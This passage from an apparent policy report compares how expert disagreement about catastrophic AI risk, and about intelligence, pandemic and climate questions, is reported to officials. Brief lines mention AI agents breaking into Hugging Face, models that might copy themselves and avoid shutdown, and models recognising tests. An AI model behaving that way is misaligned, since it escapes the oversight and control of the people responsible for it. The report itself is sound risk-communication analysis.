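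The assessment is less helpful on what to do about AI as a whole. The suggested measures include monitoring AI systems after release and pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. A pause would cost vastly more than monitoring, and officials can't tell from the assessment how worried they would have to be to choose a pause. The AI chapter includes no measures for response and recovery, on the grounds that the ways AI could cause a catastrophe are too uncertain. That reasoning seems hasty, because if AI makes wars and pandemics worse, the food and medical stockpiles recommended in the nuclear chapter would also help with AI.

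Willis and colleagues also made some strong judgements about likelihood without numbers. They found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could occur in the next 30 years, and described such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". Their footnote for the 30-year claim cites only an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are a mirage, which is weak support for a claim about the next three decades. A year earlier, GO-Science had written that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat. The two statements are compatible, since both describe missing evidence, but the first sounds reassuring and the second alarming. Elsewhere, Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence doesn't mean low probability, but a busy reader will probably conclude that they consider takeover very unlikely.

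The chapter does cite some probabilities. In three surveys of AI researchers, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5, 5 and 2 per cent, and in another study 80 participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent. That study is probably the 2022 tournament, which had 80 experts and the same median among its AI specialists. If so, the chapter omits the superforecasters' median of 0.73 per cent, which would have shown how much the estimate depends on who is asked. The summary includes none of these figures, even though the entry for nuclear war gives a range from almost nothing to over 80 per cent. Giving a range for AI too would have told Congress more without committing the researchers to a view of their own.

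Congress also wanted to know whether each risk would rise or fall over the next ten years. A table in the final chapter lists AI risk as increasing, but the text on the same page says the uncertainty is too great to judge the change with any confidence. Readers who want a simpler verdict may produce their own, as the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. did in *Global Existential Risks* when he placed a table of his own interpretation above the original summary table.

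The law doesn't require another assessment until December 2033. A probability would also have become outdated, but officials could have compared it with newer surveys. They would find it harder to judge whether "no compelling evidence" still holds after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because Willis and colleagues didn't specify what would count as compelling.

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), also at RAND, asked 24 US experts which legal and policy measures would do most to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. They used an online Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. People can compare measures in this way even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, though they would still need some idea of the risk to decide how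 much to spend.

### Which objections apply to distributions and camps

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that estimates vary by orders of magnitude is an objection only to single figures. They made the point by printing the tournament's quartiles, which reported the distribution simply and informed their readers well. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculated a best estimate of 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI but preferred to show the result as a chart, because a mean misleads when the probabilities behind it are so uncertain. A chart is also less likely to carry false authority, since few people would mistake answers ranging from nearly zero to 12 per cent for a measurement.

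The lack of past cases or a theory counts as much against a distribution as against a single figure, since all the guesses in a chart could be wrong in the same direction. Biased recruitment changes the shape of the chart as well as its middle. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters may start from the published medians of earlier tournaments, especially if they earn money for predicting one another's answers. The answers would then move closer together without any new evidence, and officials would see a narrower spread and think the experts had begun to agree.

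Presenting named camps avoids more of these objections, if the adviser reports each camp's reasons and leaves out its median. The size of each camp still depends on who was recruited, but an argument is equally strong whether six people hold it or sixty. Reporting reasons also comes closer to meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a government be able to explain itself to the public. They praised the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and said policymakers should ignore surveys that report only aggregate numbers.

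A good argument from one camp would still not be enough for them to accept a costly restriction, since reasonable people in the other camp reject that argument. But a government could use the camps' cruxes to announce in advance which test results would lead it to reconsider. One such result could be a finding that AI models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory, and the public could check whether it had happened.

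## How intelligence, climate and pandemic advisers have reported disagreement

Governments have had to act on divided expert advice in many fields besides AI. In 2011, US intelligence officials gave President Barack Obama conflicting probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In 2021, US agencies that disagreed about the origin of Covid-19 reported how many took each side. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) left a poorly understood cause of sea-level rise out of its main projection in 2007. British scientists gave ministers a single agreed view of the pandemic. AI advisers can borrow parts of these methods, but AI experts have less evidence in common than these advisers did, and their estimates are much further apart.

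### The Abbottabad estimates

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on published accounts of the discussions about whether bin Laden was in the compound. At a meeting in March 2011, the leader of the CIA team hunting him put the chance as high as 95 per cent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60 per cent. Most of the others said around 80, and some said 40 or even 30. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and reportedly settled on 50-50.

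According to Morell, the officials had all seen the same intelligence and differed because of their past experience. Taking part in the debate over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction had made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence. The lowest estimate came from a "Red Team", a group of analysts told to argue against the main view.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single one. Suppose that 40 of the 100 marbles in one urn are red, and 80 of the 100 in another. Someone who picks an urn without knowing which is which, then draws a marble, has a

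0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 per cent

chance of drawing a red one. Anyone who acts as if the chance were lower is giving extra weight to the first urn for no reason. If there is good reason to think the higher figure twice as credible as the lower, the answer becomes 67 per cent.

The average of the four estimates, 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent, is 69 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the Red Team's 40 per cent, because its members had orders to be sceptical. Leaving that figure out raises the average to 78 per cent. But the team leader, who estimated 95 per cent, may have put too much faith in their own team's work, and leaving out that figure too lowers the average to 70 per cent.

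The gap between 50 and 69 per cent could easily change a decision. A raid is worth ordering if the chance of success times the gain is larger than the chance of failure times the loss. At 50 per cent the gain has to be larger than the loss, but at 69 per cent it only has to be larger than about 45 per cent of the loss. Bin Laden was in the compound, but one result can't show which estimate was best.

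In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay argues that Obama was deciding without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not estimating the odds. Obama said later that the figures had "disguised uncertainty" instead of giving him more useful information. If Kay is right, a better average would not have answered Obama's complaint. In a 2014 radio interview on WUSF, Friedman maintained that Obama had in effect given most weight to the least credible estimates. Friedman would have told the president a weighted average and, separately, how confident the analysts were.

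Friedman and Zeckhauser also want a more useful statement of confidence. They suggest telling the decision-maker how far the estimate could move by a given date, which they call its responsiveness. For example, analysts might put the chance that bin Laden is there at 70 per cent and expect a 35 per cent chance of confirming it within a month, a 15 per cent chance of ruling it out, and a 50 per cent chance of learning nothing. The figures have to be consistent with the current estimate, and they are:

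0.35 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.50 × 70 = 70 per cent

A president who hears this has good reason to wait. There would be much less reason to wait if the analysts expected their estimate to end the month between 60 and 80 per cent, especially as bin Laden might notice in the meantime that he was being watched.

This would work well in a brief on AI. Sceptics and concerned participants already did something similar in the structured debate, where they estimated how far particular findings would change their views.

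Averaging is harder to apply to AI risk. For the four Abbottabad figures, the mean is 69 per cent, the median is 70 and the geometric mean of odds is 75, so a president can act on "about 70 per cent" without asking how the analysts calculated it. For the ten invented AI experts at the start of this report, the mean was about four times as large as the median or the geometric mean of odds, so a minister would need to know which one was used.

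Averaging also works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts both start by giving a country a 5 per cent chance of attacking its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises the estimate to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but somebody who knew both facts would be more worried than either analyst. If the two facts are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 84 per cent. Some of the evidence about AI is private to the companies, so an average of expert opinion could likewise be far too low, or too high if the private evidence is reassuring.

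Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest setting the weights by having analysts judge one another's credibility, or by having one of them, a "synthesizer", assess the others' estimates. That was feasible for Abbottabad because the Red Team's slant was explicit. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether to trust superforecasters or AI specialists, so a synthesizer would have to settle that question before writing the brief.

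### Counting agencies: the origin of Covid-19

In 2021 President Joe Biden gave the US intelligence agencies 90 days to review how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, announced the results on 27 August (ODNI, 2021). ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reported that the agencies remained divided. All of them thought two explanations plausible: natural exposure to an infected animal, and an incident connected with a laboratory.

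CBS News reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who write assessments for the whole intelligence community, favoured a natural origin for COVID-19 with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three others could not decide. In 2023 the government published a new assessment that named some of the agencies, and in January 2025 the CIA said which origin it favoured.

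| Assessment | Natural origin | Laboratory incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the Council (low confidence) | One agency (moderate) | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low) | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI, Department of Energy, CIA (low) | Probably one agency |

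In its 2021 summary, ODNI reported how many agencies were on each side, how many had reached no view, and how good each side thought its evidence was, which was more informative than saying only that experts disagreed. ODNI also reported what the agencies agreed on, including that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon and that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak.

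However, the summary contained no probabilities, and counting sides can exaggerate or hide disagreement. Suppose one agency thinks a natural origin 55 per cent likely, a second thinks it 45 per cent likely and a third thinks it 90 per cent likely. The first two are on opposite sides but only ten percentage points apart, while the first and third are on the same side but 35 points apart.

The CIA's change of position shows that a move between columns may mean little. Fortune (2025) reported that the change was not based on new intelligence. Analysts had completed the review under the Biden administration, and the new director, John Ratcliffe, ordered its release two days after he took office. The agency's estimate of the probability of a laboratory leak may have risen only from just under 50 per cent to just over, but readers understood that the CIA now believed a leak had happened.

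CP24 (2025), which carried the same report as Fortune, put "low confidence" in its headline. Al Jazeera's headline, *CIA says ‘more likely’ COVID-19 originated from a lab*, omitted the confidence level, though the article mentioned that four other agencies and the Council favoured a natural origin.

Politicians sounded more certain than the analysts. Before the release, Ratcliffe told Breitbart News that intelligence, science and common sense all pointed to a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, though he acknowledged that his agency had not reached that conclusion. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said a laboratory origin was "extremely unlikely" and that scientists widely recognised this. A listener could not have learned from either statement that US agencies were divided and mostly unsure.

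The term "low confidence" is also hard to interpret. Fortune explained that it suggests the evidence is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory", but these are separate problems. A government short of evidence might collect more, while one with contradictory evidence needs to work out which source is wrong. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence".

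Readers sometimes can't see whose confidence has changed. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that, according to a 2025 memo, two agencies revised their confidence levels about COVID's origins because of new reporting. The government blacked out the agencies' names and the reasons, so outside readers can't tell which explanation the new reporting supported.

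Governments could ask organisations that test AI models, such as METR and national AI institutes, to publish their own conclusions and confidence levels in this format. This would improve on the UK's phrase "many experts", because readers would at least know who held each view.

But the Covid-19 agencies were choosing the more likely of two explanations, and a count suits that kind of question. Most AI experts, including many worried ones, put the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent. Nine out of nine organisations might therefore say a catastrophe is unlikely, even if their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 40 per cent. The US also has an official list of intelligence agencies, whereas nobody has settled which AI organisations should be counted. Adding three companies or three safety groups could change the result.

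### Sea-level rise and the missing ice

The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending on greenhouse gas emissions. An official who compared the two would probably conclude that the worst case had improved.

The 2007 range left out rapid changes in ice flow. Observers had seen glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speed up, but the models could not reproduce this. The summary for policymakers acknowledged the omission and estimated that the upper end would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres, to as much as 79 centimetres, if this flow increased in line with temperature. It added that larger values could not be excluded, but the table of results had only the lower figures.

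*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the emphasis on agreement in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had drawn attention to the expected outcome, and that published numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds. It said governments also needed to understand "the more extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or downplay." The text on Grist points out that the IPCC had narrowed its range for sea-level rise and lowered the upper end just as observations were showing that the models lacked important processes. The IPCC's 2001 summary had also estimated how much the West Antarctic ice sheet might contribute after 2100, but the 2007 summary didn't mention that ice sheet.

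Michael Oppenheimer, who made this criticism, had himself been a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science* from others who knew the report, called it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk. The panel itself explained that the published research gave it no basis for a number. It also attributed the narrower range mainly to better information, and said the 2001 report would have had similar ranges if it had treated uncertainty in the same way.

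The defenders may well be right about the panel's motives, since authors who assess published research can't responsibly invent a figure that no study supports. But Oppenheimer and colleagues were right about the effect on readers. A coastal planner who took 59 centimetres from the table would have treated it as a worst case, though the panel never claimed it was one.

The 2021 report handled the same problem better. It gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. Separately, it gave a low-confidence projection of a rise approaching two metres, which it could not rule out because scientists did not understand ice sheets well enough. A dashed line outside the chart's shaded range showed this possibility, reaching about 1.6 metres in 2100. The panel based this projection partly on expert elicitation and partly on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse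 under their own weight.

By then the panel was using scales from guidance it had issued to authors in 2010. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they have enough confidence and numerical evidence, they can also give a likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
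|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Rating evidence and agreement separately is useful because experts may all agree on the basis of two weak studies, or disagree about how to interpret fifty good ones. More research would probably help in the first case, while in the second an official needs to hear the competing interpretations.

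The scales can still mislead people, because a "likely" range may leave out up to a third of the probability. The 2021 sea-level range left about a one in six chance of a rise above 101 centimetres, even before counting the low-confidence ice processes. Those processes have no assigned probability, so an official can't put the two-metre rise into a cost-benefit calculation. An engineer could still use it, for example to check whether a flood barrier built for one metre could later be raised to two.

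AI advisers could fairly easily copy the ratings for evidence and agreement. They would probably rate the evidence that some models recognise when they are being tested as medium or robust, and agreement as high. They would rate the evidence that people will lose control of AI as limited and agreement as low, which is more informative than calling the claim "hotly disputed".

The dashed line is harder to adapt to AI risk. Climate scientists largely agree on how much water expands as it warms and roughly how fast mountain glaciers melt, so they could calculate a main range and show the disputed contribution from other ice separately. They also have yearly measurements of sea level and geological evidence of how high it was in earlier warm periods. For an AI catastrophe there is no agreed part to calculate first, so an adviser who copied the chart could draw only the dashed line.

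The panel's way of handling government decisions would suit an AI brief better. It gives a separate range for each path of future emissions. Under very low emissions, for example, the likely sea-level rise by 2100 is only 28 to 55 centimetres. An AI brief could similarly give experts' estimates of the risk if developers build as fast as they can, and again if governments require particular safeguards. It would then report Paul Christiano's "coin flip" estimate together with the condition he attached to it.

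### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has examined whether ministers heard a wide enough range of scientific opinion. It reached a different conclusion about the years before the pandemic than about the pandemic itself.

The Inquiry's first report, in 2024, covered preparation and found that ministers "were not presented with a broad enough range of scientific opinion", as quoted in The Independent. It also found that advisory groups had too little freedom to express dissent and that the government had planned mainly for influenza. Civil Service World reported that the Inquiry called groupthink, the tendency of group members to think alike, a "systemic flaw". In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one scientist agreed that the consensus about flu had been very broad, but thought it unrealistic to expect ministers without scientific training to ask the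 right questions.

The second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), covers decisions during the pandemic. Hallett examined the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 and drew on more than 350 scientists. After each meeting, officials wrote the minutes as a consensus statement. This followed a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which had recommended giving governments "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

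The minutes of SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, left out minority and dissenting opinions. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who sat on SAGE's modelling group, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that giving policymakers a single view leaves them too few options and steers them towards particular decisions. SAGE rated its confidence in some findings, but only occasionally. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England and SAGE's co-chair, said it should have done so more thoroughly from the beginning.

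Whitty pointed out that ministers could also learn about the spread of opinion in other ways. He and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, described it when they briefed the prime minister, and departmental officials could watch SAGE's meetings. Hallett was not fully convinced. A spoken briefing helps only the people who hear it or see a record of it, and it was unclear whether the officials felt able to challenge the minutes.

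The range of opinion had often narrowed before anyone wrote the minutes. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to invite scientists who were already "known". A member of the modelling group said that researchers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had dominated it, and that this made its advice less robust. Scientists also guessed at what ministers would accept. John Edmunds said the group had been slow to model lockdowns in early March 2020 because he was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable.

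Even so, Hallett concluded that the consensus approach was effective on balance. It added at most about two days, according to one of the modelling group's chairs, and it brought several disciplines together. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, argued that a prime minister who heard many opinions would ask the two top advisers which one to believe, and would then rely on one person's view. Obama's experience gives this some support, since he heard several estimates and had to weigh them himself. But much of the evidence for the system came from people who had helped run it, and nobody could test how ministers would have done with a fuller account.

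For future emergencies, Hallett wants the minutes to state the group's confidence, highlight the main uncertainties and explain their causes. She also recommends a register of experts, refreshed through open calls for applications, so that advisers don't have to rely on people they know. A similar register would have made the AI tournament's choice of experts easier to defend.

In September 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson heard dissent directly at a "challenge" meeting with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, and scientists who disagreed with the main advice. But he may not have been able to judge between the competing views. Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand" and struggled with doubling times. Helen MacNamara, a senior civil servant, said many ministers lacked confidence with technical material.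 Readers of an AI brief may need to understand the same concepts, since it may compare risk estimates as ratios or in percentage points and give forecasts of progress as doubling times.

The strongest argument for keeping SAGE's minutes short was that it was advising in an emergency. Hallett thought that recording every variant of opinion would have caused much longer delays, and that this was unrealistic when the virus was spreading quickly. The argument is weak for the International AI Safety Report because its writers have months and could print a reviewer's objection beside the relevant passage.

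Whitty said that SAGE should report a consensus only where scientists really held one. SAGE's members could test their models against daily hospital figures, so everyone knew within weeks if infections rose faster than a modeller expected. AI researchers have no such daily check on the risk of catastrophe, so a group that agreed on a single statement might just be leaving out whatever its members could not settle.

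## Medians, distributions or named camps: the evidence on what helps officials

Advisers who report expert disagreement to governments usually leave out something officials need, and what they leave out depends partly on the format. The table shows, for each case, whether readers could learn how many experts held each view and why.

| Case | Format | Numbers on each side | Reasons | What readers could miss |
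|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK frontier AI papers, 2023 | Words, scenarios | No | Mostly the worried side's | How likely either side thought loss of control was |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Words, scenarios | No | Both sides' | That some experts think loss of control likely |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | A median for each group | Yes | Yes, in the full results | How much the groups overlapped |
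| Structured debate, 2023 | Two named camps | Equal by design | Yes, with cruxes | Everyone between 1 and 10 per cent |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Median, mean and spread | Yes | No | The many high answers behind "5 per cent" |
| Standing expert panel, 2025–26 | Medians, spread | Yes | Yes | Conditions such as "if AGI arrives before 2100" |
| RAND assessment, 2024 | Words | No | Yes | How AI compares with the other hazards |
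| Abbottabad, 2011 | Individual estimates, spoken | Yes | Partly | An overall estimate to act on |
| Covid-19 origins, 2021 | Count of agencies, with confidence | Yes | Briefly | How far apart the agencies were |
| IPCC on sea level, 2007 | Range | No | Yes | Faster ice flow, missing from the table of results |
| SAGE minutes, 2020–22 | Agreed statement | No | Partly | Minority opinions |

A direct test of whether one format leads to better decisions would give one group of officials a median and another group two named camps, then compare their decisions. The closest experiments are about insurance, art, health, climate change and development aid, not AI risk, and only a few involved officials.

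### Experts who disagree and experts who are unsure

If one expert puts a risk at 0.5 per cent and another at 2 per cent, an adviser can report both figures or say that the experts put it between 0.5 and 2 per cent. The separate figures show that the experts disagree, while the range makes it look as if they agree and are both unsure.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two sources with the same vague message to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other. They also thought the contradictory sources less credible. Smithson suggests that a contradiction makes people suspicious of the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one.

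However, the preference was strong only when the possible outcome was good. When it was bad, participants split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was very probable, they preferred the sources that contradicted each other, perhaps because the contradiction left some hope that the less gloomy source was right. An AI catastrophe is a bad outcome that most experts think improbable, so these studies give little reason to expect officials to prefer a vague range. They do suggest that openly divided experts will seem less credible, because that effect didn't depend on whether the outcome was good or bad.

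Insurers work with uncertain probabilities, so they may be a better guide to officials than the general public is. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries and found that they charged more to insure a risk when experts disagreed about its probability than when the forecast was merely imprecise.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, ran a similar test with 80 people at US insurance companies, about two thirds of them actuaries. Participants priced insurance for homes against fire, flood and hurricane. Each severely damaged home would cost the insurer $100,000. Two modelling firms advising them either agreed on a 1 per cent chance of damage, agreed on a range from 0.5 to 2 per cent, or disagreed, with one confidently giving 0.5 per cent and the other 2. Each participant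 priced all three hazards, with a different kind of advice for each. The table gives the average premium (a geometric mean) for a year's cover.

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5 to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

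Overall, insurers charged 4.5 per cent more when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a range, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They charged more for flood and hurricane, though the differences were not statistically significant, and 8.3 per cent less for fire, which was just significant. These results give the French finding little support. At least for these professionals, it hardly mattered whether the uncertainty came from a disagreement or a shared range.

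Uncertainty of either kind had a bigger effect, raising premiums by 25 to 30 per cent compared with an agreed figure of 1 per cent. Some of that increase may come from how insurers averaged the figures rather than from a dislike of uncertainty. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, but the ordinary mean is 1.25, so an insurer who used the ordinary mean would charge 25 per cent more.

Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium. However, they subtracted $1,125, when the expected loss was $1,250 (1.25 per cent of $100,000). With the correct figure, the average margin would be about $857 for the range and $823 for the disagreement, compared with $632 when both firms said 1 per cent. The insurers probably did want something extra for the uncertainty, but less than the headline increase suggests.

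The insurers' opinions of the two firms may be more useful to AI advisers than the prices. For fire, all 26 participants who saw the firms agree on a figure thought both were competent, but only 15 of the 25 who saw them disagree thought so. For hurricanes, disagreement made no real difference, and just over half of those who saw the firms agree on an exact probability thought something was unusual about the agreement. Insurers have long records of house fires but depend on models for hurricanes, so they may expect experts to disagree where data are poor. AI risk is more like the hurricane case, so an official who knows how little data there is may not think less of AI experts for disagreeing, and might reasonably be suspicious of a brief in which they all agreed.

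A government that pays for AI safeguards is buying protection, whereas the insurers were selling it. Uncertainty that makes a seller raise the price could make a buyer decide not to buy at all. In *Insurance Demand under Ambiguity and Conflict for Extreme Risks*, a survey of a large representative French sample, more than a quarter of respondents refused to buy insurance against unlikely events.

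Showing exactly where experts disagree may help. Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery and choosing between pairs of experts who checked paintings for forgeries. In a typical case, one pair agreed that between 8 and 12 of 20 works were genuine, while in the other pair one expert said 8 and the other said 12. When participants saw only these totals, they preferred the pair that agreed on a range in 65 per cent of choices. When they could see the verdict on each painting, the share fell to 57 per cent. The choices were hypothetical and unrewarded, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the result supports listing the points on which AI experts agree and disagree alongside their final estimates.

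Officials might not notice the difference between a disagreement and a range. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people making choices about money treated the two alike when they saw each separately. They strongly disliked the disagreement only when they had to choose between it and the range. A minister usually sees only one version of a brief, so might remember camps at 0.12 and 20 per cent as "somewhere between 0.12 and 20 per cent" and forget that the experts were split.

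Baillon et al. (2012) found that people gave extra weight to sources that expressed certainty. A camp that insists on its figure could therefore influence a minister more than one that admits doubt, even if the cautious camp has better evidence. An adviser can reduce this effect by reporting how confident each camp is and why.

### How people read ranges, words and curves

*The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) reports three studies that tested ranges in mock intelligence forecasts. Participants who judged a forecast in hindsight tended to blame the forecaster less and find them more credible when the forecast was a range instead of a single figure. This is convenient for advisers but isn't evidence that ranges improve decisions, since a range as wide as "5 to 60 per cent" is very hard to prove wrong. In one study,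 participants also thought a range more useful when the probability was high and a single figure more useful when it was low. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are low, which may be another reason officials ask for one number.

A range leaves readers to guess where inside it the answer probably lies. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews influenced that guess, even after allowing for numeracy and general reasoning ability. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Given the ten invented experts' range of 0.1 to 80 per cent, a sceptical minister could imagine that most of the answers are near the bottom, and a worried one that most are about halfway up. Adding "half of the answers are below 3.5 per cent" would leave much less room for such different readings.

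Another risk is that readers simply take the middle of the range. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015) reanalysed a study by Budescu and colleagues of how members of the public in 24 countries understood the IPCC's probability terms. Participants read sentences with terms such as "very unlikely" and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. About three quarters of the best estimates were within five percentage points of the midpoint of the participant's own range.

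These people had come up with their own ranges, and might treat an expert's range differently. But a reader who likewise took the midpoint of 0.1 to 80 per cent would get about 40 per cent, more than eleven times the median. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at between 0.25 and 12 per cent, a range whose midpoint is about 6 per cent, twice the median. AI estimates usually bunch near the bottom with a few very high ones, so the midpoint will nearly always make the risk look higher than the typical expert thinks it is.

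Budescu and colleagues found that people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 per cent than the writers intended. Printing the numerical range beside the term reduced the error but didn't remove it. If readers of AI advice do the same, they will take "highly unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the adviser meant, and "very likely" to mean a lower one. Even simple ranges confused some participants. Smithson had to discard about a fifth of the 10,792 responses because the estimates were in an impossible order, such as a best estimate above the highest one.

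Two ranges can look like a disagreement even when one is only less precise than the other. In *Conflict and Ambiguity*, Smithson tested 395 adults and found that they saw conflict between two ranges with the same midpoint when one lay inside the other. If one group put a risk at 4 to 6 per cent and another put it at 1 to 9 per cent, both ranges would centre on 5 per cent, but an official could easily conclude that the groups disagree about the size of the risk. The adviser should therefore explain that the second group is less sure.

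A chart of all the answers avoids some of these problems, but some charts are hard to read. In *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, Ibrekk and Morgan (1987) showed nine kinds of chart to well-educated people with little or no technical training. Participants estimated the average of an uncertain quantity and the chance that it would exceed a certain value or fall between two values. Different charts worked best for different tasks. People who half remembered some statistics did no better than the others.

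The cumulative curve, which shows what share of the probability lies at or below each value, badly misled some participants about the average. The ten invented experts' answers show how this can happen. Their cumulative curve passes the halfway mark at the median, 3.5 per cent, but nothing on it marks the mean, 15.9 per cent.

A dot plot is simpler. For ten experts, an adviser can print one dot for each answer. For a large survey, the adviser can use a quantile dot plot, one of the displays Scientific American describes, in which a small number of dots each stand for an equal share of the answers. If the answers to the AI Impacts question about extremely bad outcomes were shown with 20 dots, each dot would represent a twentieth of the 2,704 respondents, and about eight dots would be at 10 per cent or above.

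The adviser still has to choose a scale. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 100 per cent, seven of the ten invented experts fall in the first tenth of the chart and the expert who said 80 is far from the rest, so high estimates look like outliers. On a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the probability by ten, the dots spread out fairly evenly and 80 per cent looks quite close to 20, so the experts look evenly divided. An adviser with room for only one chart should mark the government's own threshold on it, so that readers can count the dots on either side whichever scale it uses.

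### Whether disagreement costs advisers trust

Advisers may worry that officials will stop trusting experts who admit to disagreeing. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. It separated disagreement among experts from three other kinds of uncertainty: numerical ranges and probabilities, known gaps in knowledge, and the general warning that science may change. Seventeen of the 48 publications it reviewed reported that disagreement had negative effects, such as reducing belief in the message, trust in its source or the sense that scientists were certain.

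The overall pattern in the experiments Gustafson and Rice list is fairly clear, and it suggests that readers mind a numerical range much less than disagreement. Gustafson and Rice also conclude that disagreement never had a positive effect and that numerical ranges never had a negative one, but their table contains an exception to each claim. In an experiment about electromagnetic fields, disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. In research on chemical hazards, ranges made a source seem more trustworthy but less expert. Many of the experiments were also small.

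Vague words may reduce trust more than numbers do. In five experiments included in the review, with 5,633 participants (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020), expressing uncertainty in words slightly reduced people's trust in the source and their own certainty, while expressing it in numbers did not. An adviser who avoids figures to seem more trustworthy may therefore be trusted less.

The average effect of disagreement seems to be small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found an effect of −0.12 standard deviations. This would place the average person who read about a disagreement at about the 45th percentile of those who didn't. Acknowledging gaps in knowledge increased credibility by only 0.09 standard deviations.

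The effect also depends on the subject. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested all four kinds of uncertainty on a US sample of 2,247 people. Disagreement had some negative effects for climate change but none for labels on genetically modified food or hazards from machinery, and AI risk could follow either pattern.

People's existing opinions also affect how they respond to information about expert disagreement. According to the review, reading about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less supportive. Another pair of experiments varied the share of experts said to agree on an environmental policy, using figures such as 60, 80 or 98 per cent. Higher agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who didn't, possibly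 because it confirmed their suspicion that scientists collude. Reporting that "four in ten experts put the risk at 10 per cent or more" could have a similar effect on a minister who distrusts the experts.

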